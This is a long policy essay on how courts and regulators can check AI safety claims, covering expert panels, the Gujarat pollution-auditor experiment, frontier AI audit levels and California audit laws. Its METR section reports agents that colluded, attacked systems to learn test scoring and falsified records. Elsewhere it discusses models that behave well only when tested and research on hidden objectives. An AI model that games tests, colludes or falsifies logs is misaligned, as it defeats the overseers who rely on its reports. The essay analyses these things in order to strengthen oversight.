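A machine-checked proof makes most of Goldman's indirect evidence unnecessary. Anthropic's interest in how people see its models cannot make a false proof pass, and it doesn't matter how many experts agree. The checker also catches errors hidden in obfuscated arguments, because it examines every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says in ordinary language, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

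Without such a check, even specialists can take a long time to decide whether a result is right. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Claude developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it worked, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. When the researcher Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices in April 2024, experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Daniel Simon, a well-known quantum computing researcher, posted a related claim in August 2026. Three other researchers published a theorem against his approach, and he was still revising the paper in October, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026).

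The same week as the lattice papers, outsiders faced findings they could not check at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they withheld their methods. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged a rapid move to the new standards. Filippo Valsorda is a cryptography engineer, but he could not check the findings any more than a lay person could. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tried to infer the problem from the wording of the official advice, and concluded that a common family of codes, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

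The companies had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an attack helps criminals use it. In cryptography, someone who can break a code can prove it without revealing the method, by solving a public challenge whose answer anyone can check, but only if the attack is already practical.

Most evidence about AI safety cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A proof checker can only verify a claim that is stated in exact terms and follows from definitions and stated assumptions. "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" does not qualify, because nobody has defined "help" precisely enough and nobody can derive a model's behaviour from its weights. The nearest equivalent is a test that outsiders can repeat if they have access to the model.

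Failed searches are especially hard to check. Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. That statement came without proof, and its value depends on how hard the company looked. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. A regulator should want the same details from a developer that says it looked for dangerous abilities in its model and found none.

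### Standing panels on AI

Courts appoint a panel after a dispute has begun. The European Union and the United Nations have set up permanent panels on AI, which can start work before anyone sues.

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Commission chooses members for their expertise and their independence from AI developers. In March 2025 it capped the panel at 60 members, and that June it invited applications for two-year terms.

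The panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for stricter rules. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the market, but it does not have to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf.

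This arrangement makes good use of experts who cannot be sure, because an alert requires only a reasoned suspicion. The panel can act without first agreeing that a model is dangerous. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the panel will use it well or whether the Commission will heed its alerts.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the names, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's main task is to write an annual report on what researchers know about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The first is due in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July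 2026. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel's remit excludes military uses.

The UN panel cannot demand information from a company or trigger an investigation. Its reports could still help a court determine what experts broadly agree on, for example under Cheng's consensus rule. They will be less useful in a dispute about one company's safeguards, and a government that voted against the panel may not accept its conclusions.

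### Kantrowitz's science court

In a 1967 article in *Science*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that governments were taking advice from scientists who acted as both advocates and judges, and who mixed technical findings with political preferences. To separate these roles, he proposed that scientists on each side argue their case before a panel of other scientists, who would publish their judgement on the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. People came to call this a "science court".

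A US government task force under Kantrowitz worked out the procedure in 1976. Each side would list the factual statements it considered important, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. The two sides would then argue about the challenged statements, with cross-examination, before judges from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute.

The procedure narrows a dispute much as AI debate does, and the panel is more capable of judging it than a jury. A statistician or computer security researcher may not know how a particular AI model works but can usually follow up a criticism of how a company tested it. Elasky and colleagues' experiments suggest that this ability matters a great deal.

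Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that many technical disputes are about who should bear a risk and who gets to decide, so a ruling on the facts would not end them. The physicist Barry Casper worried that a court of eminent scientists would distract from the political choices and that the public would treat its findings as the final word.

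Events in Minnesota supported them. Farmers there were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land, and in 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on its health effects. The two sides could not agree on the terms, partly because many of the farmers also objected to how the line had been imposed on them, and the court never sat.

The objection applies only partly to AI. A science court might settle whether a safeguard blocks a certain kind of request, which is a fairly factual question. Judging whether the safeguard is "adequate" also requires deciding how much risk people should accept. A careful official could send the first question to the scientists and decide the second, but a party that expects to lose on the facts would have an incentive to argue that the two cannot be separated.

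### Disagreement, missing data and delay

Panels tend to give a single opinion, which can hide disagreement that a decision-maker needs to know about. Judge Jones's four advisers in Oregon wrote separate reports. Three found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts, but the epidemiologist thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted reasoning and methods. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, on other grounds, and described the four reports as reaching essentially the same conclusion. If the advisers had written a single report, the plaintiffs might never have learned that one adviser partly agreed with their experts.

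The difference between a unanimous panel and a split one can change a safety decision. Suppose four experts each judge correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, and the decision-maker starts at even odds that a system is safe. If all four say it is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.4%. If three say so and one disagrees, the chance is about 6%. Under the 2% limit from the earlier approval example, the first system passes and the second does not, yet a joint report might present both as safe in the panel's view. Real panel members are not fully independent, so even a unanimous panel is less reliable than in this calculation.

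A panel also cannot judge evidence it never receives. Pointer told his panel to review existing research rather than do its own, which was reasonable because scientists had published a good deal about implants. A panel that reviewed only published work on an AI model would depend largely on what the developer had chosen to release. Cross-examining the panel's members would not help, since they would know no more about the unreleased evidence than the lawyers did. A panel in an AI case therefore needs either a court or regulator to obtain the company's records for it, or an auditor who has already seen them.

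Finally, panels take time. Pointer's panel needed more than two years to write its report, and most of its members thought they could have done it in one year with firmer deadlines. AI developers may replace a model several times in two years. CIRG needed only two weeks, but its members already knew the subject, had a narrow question and faced no cross-examination. A court that wanted speed and neutrality could keep a list of experts it had already screened, as one member of Pointer's panel suggested.

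Delay also favors one party. Judges in New York and Oregon put off final rulings on the implant cases until Pointer's panel had reported. If a regulator does the same with an AI model that is already on sale, the developer keeps selling it in the meantime. If the model needs approval before it can be sold, the developer has to wait, and a critic gains by asking for a panel.

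## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

Unlike an expert panel, an auditor can go into a company and collect evidence, and a regulator that trusts the auditor's report does not have to inspect anything. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. If an auditor is strict, the company can hire a more lenient one next time, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. The regulator sees only the report, so it cannot tell a clean factory from a dirty one with a lenient auditor.

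A team of economists measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and tested a way to fix it.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state had let factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered the most polluting plants to hire outside auditors, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

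The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. Plants and auditors told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. A regulator who knew no chemistry could have concluded from the price alone that some auditors were not taking the measurements. Gujarat's regulator already thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

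### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

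1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

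Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' repeat readings in both groups.

### What the second readings showed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of all readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Auditors had reason to invent readings just under the limit, because these let the plant pass without attracting attention.

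The second readings were needed to prove fraud because they ruled out another explanation for the clustering, that plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. The table gives approximate figures from the same round of visits, and its first two rows cover all the air and water pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
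| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Particle readings just under the limit remained far too common, which suggests that some auditors were still inventing results.

Part of the gap, but probably not most of it, may come from auditors honestly recording unusually clean days. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day. But plants under the new system also knew the date and had more reason to prepare for it, and the gap still shrank a lot.

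Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had records of breaking the rules.

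The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

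### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment does not show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the results, or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors could still win work through a reputation for leniency. An auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory costs is unlikely to do the laboratory work.

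When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while those reported under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. Nor did it come from auditors having more money in general, since that would have affected their work under both systems.

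### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, after the High Court approved the change. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one. But 3ie found that the repeat measurements had still not begun in 2019. Officials read the audit reports themselves, and a former official said the regulator had started with the "practicable" suggestions.

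The state had thus left out the part that could prove a report false. CAG of India, the national government's auditor, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that only six assessed the plant's total air emissions (*Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*, 2022). These omissions don't necessarily mean the reports were false, but they do suggest that nobody was checking them carefully.

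India's national rules for environmental audits, issued in August 2025, also assign auditors at random. However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails. The officer must give written reasons and get a senior official's approval. This is a weaker safeguard than a repeat reading by an independent college, because an official who wants to protect a plant could overrule an accurate report. Outsiders would find it hard to notice such a decision, because the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. In December 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

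### Random assignment in Italy and Korea

An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment by itself, because it left the rules on pay unchanged. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. From December 2012, the government drew the auditors by lot as each existing three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that switched later.

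Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, and afterwards fewer than 1% did. Towns with a randomly chosen auditor raised their net budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly by collecting more property tax. The results suggest that random assignment can have an effect without a bonus or repeat measurements, although the reform also ended reappointments and brought in thousands of new auditors. The results concern the towns' finances and do not directly show that the audit reports became more accurate.

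A randomly assigned auditor may miss things that one who knows the client well could notice. Vannutelli found larger improvements where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that a regulator may have to accept less knowledgeable auditors to get independent ones. Large Italian towns have since regained the right to choose the heads of their audit boards.

Results from company accounts in South Korea are mixed. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no improvement when regulators chose auditors for certain companies. Korea later introduced a scheme in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. Kim and Kim linked this scheme to better financial reporting. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that audit quality fell under the scheme, though companies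 that had long kept the same auditor before the switch did better. Bae and colleagues used measures such as audit hours, and Kim and Kim looked at whether reported profits were suspiciously smooth. Neither measure can show whether a particular set of accounts was false, in the way that a second reading of a chimney's emissions can show whether the first was false.

### Which AI claims can someone measure twice?

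*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, cites the Gujarat experiment when it recommends that companies ideally not select or pay their own auditors. AI developers are also tempted to choose lenient auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that developers can "opinion-shop" for lax evaluators and decide which auditors get privileged access.

A public body could appoint the auditors instead. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that this would reduce conflicts of interest but cause delays. Public appointment would not remove the conflict if the auditor sold other services to the same developer. Random assignment also requires many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if only three firms can examine an advanced AI model, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them.

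Repeat measurement is harder to apply to AI. The regulator in Gujarat could catch a false report by comparing two numbers, but this works for only some claims about AI.

Retesting works best for test scores. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests, but when a second team sends it 500 new requests of the same kind, it refuses 91%. If the true rate were 97%, chance would rarely move the second result by more than 1.5 percentage points, so something else must explain the gap. The cause may be innocent, such as a newer version of the model or different settings, so the developer has to preserve the exact version the auditor tested. The second team also needs new requests, because a model trained on the old ones would get the same inflated score again. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could still pass both times, just as a factory could run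 its filters for every announced visit.

A second auditor can check an incident log by counting the incidents again, even though nobody can repeat the events themselves. Suppose a developer's log lists 90 incidents. The auditor searches a random sample of the raw records without looking at the log and finds 20 incidents, 15 of which are in the log. The log then seems to contain about three-quarters of all incidents, which puts the true total at around 120. Because the sample is small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 170. It could be higher if some incidents are hard for both the developer and the auditor to spot. A developer could also defeat the check by keeping few raw records, so a regulator would have to specify in advance which records developers must keep.

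The method largely fails for the claim that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour, because if a second team also finds nothing, the regulator still does not know whether the first auditor looked properly. Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden danger, that a second team rechecks 20% of audits, and that it finds a danger half the time there is one. An auditor who does no work and always reports finding nothing would then be contradicted in

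0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.5% of audits.

In Gujarat, about 44% of readings under the old system were actually over the limit. If the colleges had been rechecking 20% of readings, they would have contradicted an auditor who always invented a passing result on about 9% of all readings (0.44 × 0.20). Over 50 independent reports, the chance of at least one contradiction would be 99% for the pollution auditor and 22% for the AI auditor. Even if contradicted, the AI auditor could reply that a careful search might have missed the same thing. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would do little good, because one who did no work would earn almost the same bonus as a careful one.

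A regulator could instead test the auditor. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. They did not need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. For AI, a regulator could hide a known dangerous behaviour in a copy of a model and give the copy to the auditor, as airports test screeners with dummy weapons.

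Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. A test like this can expose an auditor who does no work or has too little access. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so an auditor who finds every planted one could still miss an accidental one.

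## Independent audits of AI companies

The auditors in Gujarat could go to the chimney themselves, but an outsider examining an AI company depends on the company for almost everything, including the model, the records of its training and tests, and the staff who can explain them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with a standard. They want such audits to become routine for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. Several of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more evaluation.

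### What an audit examines

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the software around them, its computers, and how it makes decisions. A company may guard its public chatbot well but leave the model's weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. Records of computer use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews and meeting minutes can show whether the people responsible for stopping unsafe releases have ever stopped one.

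An accurate audit can still mislead if it leaves out some of a company's models. Companies run many models at once, including research prototypes and special versions for particular customers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Even a careful audit of ChatGPT would have missed it. Audit findings also go out of date as a company changes its models and the software around them.

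A judge who reads an audit report has to trust that the company showed the auditor the right systems and complete records, that the auditor was competent and frank, and that nothing important has changed since the audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers of an audit how much they are taking on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

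| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
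| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has found an unknown way round the monitoring |

At AAL-1, auditors send requests to several versions of one system and can turn its safety filters on and off. They also read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. These checks can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They do not show whether staff follow the paperwork, and they offer no protection against deliberate concealment.

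AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They remove all the safeguards, repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but only in the areas they sample. If one of a company's 30 internal systems is dangerous, an auditor who examines six at random has a 20% chance of including it. The chance could be zero if the company suggests which six to examine.

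At AAL-3, auditors have full access to every model, including its weights, and may examine any process or decision. They also account for the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 2.85 million, the missing 150,000 chip-days could come from idle or faulty chips, or from a secret training run that used 5,000 chips all month. Auditors at this level should catch most concealment, but not concealment by a company that has tampered with the monitoring equipment or colluded with others. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high. They also require someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

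AAL-4 is supposed to work even if the company tries hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, test samples of the hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

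These levels help a court because a judge who does not understand the tests can still ask which assumptions an auditor made. But the lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements, not measured success rates. One way to measure success rates would be to plant known flaws in models, as Marks and colleagues did in their auditing experiment.

### METR at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July incident, on terms set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test the models were taking had contributed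 to the incident.

The agreement did not allow the investigators to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were good enough. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The period they covered ended on 13 July, but agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that date.

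OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed even to its own researchers.

METR established from this material that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the records. All the falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden.

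METR also checked whether its data were complete. On the first two visits it had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out this limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This resembles the check on incident logs described in the previous section. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the records, so the check was much better at catching accidental omissions than deliberate ones.

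Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two datasets. A third summarised an attacking agent's deception without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign that the model had lied to protect other agents, but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies. An investigator could reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with another company's model, if the company under investigation agreed to let that model process its records.

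OpenAI also had considerable influence over what METR published. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had included more than 100. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after hearing OpenAI's comments.

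METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Even so, METR acknowledged in a footnote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought these terms disqualified the work. One argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse access next time. Others replied that it was limited but much better than having only the company's account.

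The objection is strongest for the questions METR could not ask. A court could reasonably use METR's findings on how the agents behaved, because METR read original records, tested their completeness and disclosed the weaknesses. But the findings do not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is the hardest question in California's lawsuit. A single assurance level would not show this unevenness. METR saw more of the agents' raw reasoning than an AAL-1 auditor might, but it spent less time on site than most AAL-1 audits take and learned almost nothing about the rest of the company.

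### Two California laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how, but neither requires a company to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A reasonable fee from the company does not count. Auditors also may not assign someone to an audit if that person held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

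The law is weaker on auditors taking jobs with the company after the audit. An early draft banned them from doing so for a year, but the final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to please it.

Each audit report must explain what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. A judge needs this information, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. A court could order the company to hand it over during a lawsuit, but customers and the public may never see it.

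SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and on funding changes relevant to their independence. The state can suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor work.

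After the Hugging Face incident, Newsom decided that the laws would take effect too slowly. In an executive order of 18 September, he told officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). He also asked for expert advice on tougher measures, such as stationing auditors inside AI companies.

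### Recommendations for compulsory audits

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich had advised on them. Under the main proposals listed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy a model. Officials could order a company to shut a model down in an emergency.

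The group's more important recommendation for auditors' independence was that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assignment would bring California closer to the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more accurately once plants could no longer choose or pay them. The group also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing. While audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would give companies a reason to buy smaller ones.

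These are only proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

An early version of SB 813 would have made certification a full defence against claims for injury or property damage, so a certified developer could have won even if the auditor had missed an obvious danger. A later version instead created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The burden of disproving this would have fallen on the injured person, who has less access to the evidence than the developer.

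Under the law as enacted, an audit that follows a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can therefore treat the audit as evidence of care and still find against the company. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the exact meaning unclear but expects that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

This compromise is better than either draft because it lets the injured person show that the audit was narrow, out of date or based on the company's unchecked claims. But jurors may give an official-looking audit too much weight. In the mock-jury experiment by Cooper and colleagues, people relied more on experts' credentials when the testimony was hard to follow, and most jurors will find an AI audit hard to follow.

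An audit can also be used against the company that commissioned it. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to fix it. If the company ignores a reported flaw that later causes harm, the report is strong evidence that it knew about the danger. This gives companies a good reason to fix problems, but also a reason to keep audits out of areas where they expect problems. A court should therefore ask who set the audit's scope before giving the company credit for passing.

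### Laws elsewhere

California's earlier AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law requires an outside audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

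The state laws also leave gaps in what a compliance audit would cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partially, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots not at all. They find that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the first three fully and social harms partially. Under the code, companies should also use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

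Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no report broke the law or was not covered by it. A law on frontier AI could avoid this problem by having officials decide which companies it covers.

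### Auditors by 31 December

In December 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. They had signed an accord in September that set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the new deadlines:

| Date | What each company promised to do by then |
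|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards for their controls. An auditor could use that month to criticise weak drafts, but the company would still choose both the auditor and the standards.

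The government task force that negotiated the dates may not seem neutral to some companies, because one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Department of War's case against Anthropic.

A judge can easily tell whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but that is of little use unless the judge also knows what the auditor may examine and who will see the results.

### Reasons to distrust an audit, and some remedies

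SB 813 bans audit fees that depend on the result, but a company can still influence its auditor because it can hire a more lenient one next year. METR's experience suggests that removing the fee is not enough either. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor would be freer to criticise if the state assigned it and the law guaranteed its access, though it might then come under pressure from the state.

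A legal right of access would also stop companies from shutting out an auditor who asks awkward questions. Without one, it could help to make companies publish the auditor's list of what it could not see. Readers could then treat each unexplained gap as a bad sign, much as a regulator can treat a missing test score. Companies will have legitimate reasons for some gaps, because they need to protect their model weights and their customers' data. Auditors can often examine this material securely by working on the company's premises or on computers that the company monitors.

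Finding enough good auditors will be harder. Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those who have just left may know too much about a former employer's work to judge it independently. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for each part of the job, under a system of accreditation. Accounting firms could supply more auditors, since AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet many of its requirements by following their own profession's rules. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but that is a different skill from getting a dangerous answer out of a model. If good auditors are scarce, regulators should probably send them first to the companies with the most capable models.

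Auditors also lack a settled standard to apply. Under SB 53 a developer writes its own safety framework, so an auditor might accurately report that a company followed its framework even if the framework is weak. State standards would help, but officials could easily choose tests that go out of date within months. In the meantime, auditors can still usefully check factual claims without agreement on how safe is safe enough. They can repeat a test and compare the scores, or find out whether managers approved a release before the safety team had finished.

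Finally, people may treat a clean report as proof that a system is safe. Suppose that 10% of systems have a serious flaw, and that an audit finds 60% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Among systems that pass, the share with a serious flaw is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%.

The audit has more than halved the risk, but it is still above the 2% limit from the earlier approval example. The audit would have to find at least 82% of serious flaws to bring the risk below that limit. If the company deliberately hides serious flaws and the auditor accepts its statements without checking them, the audit might find almost none of them, and the risk would stay close to 10%.

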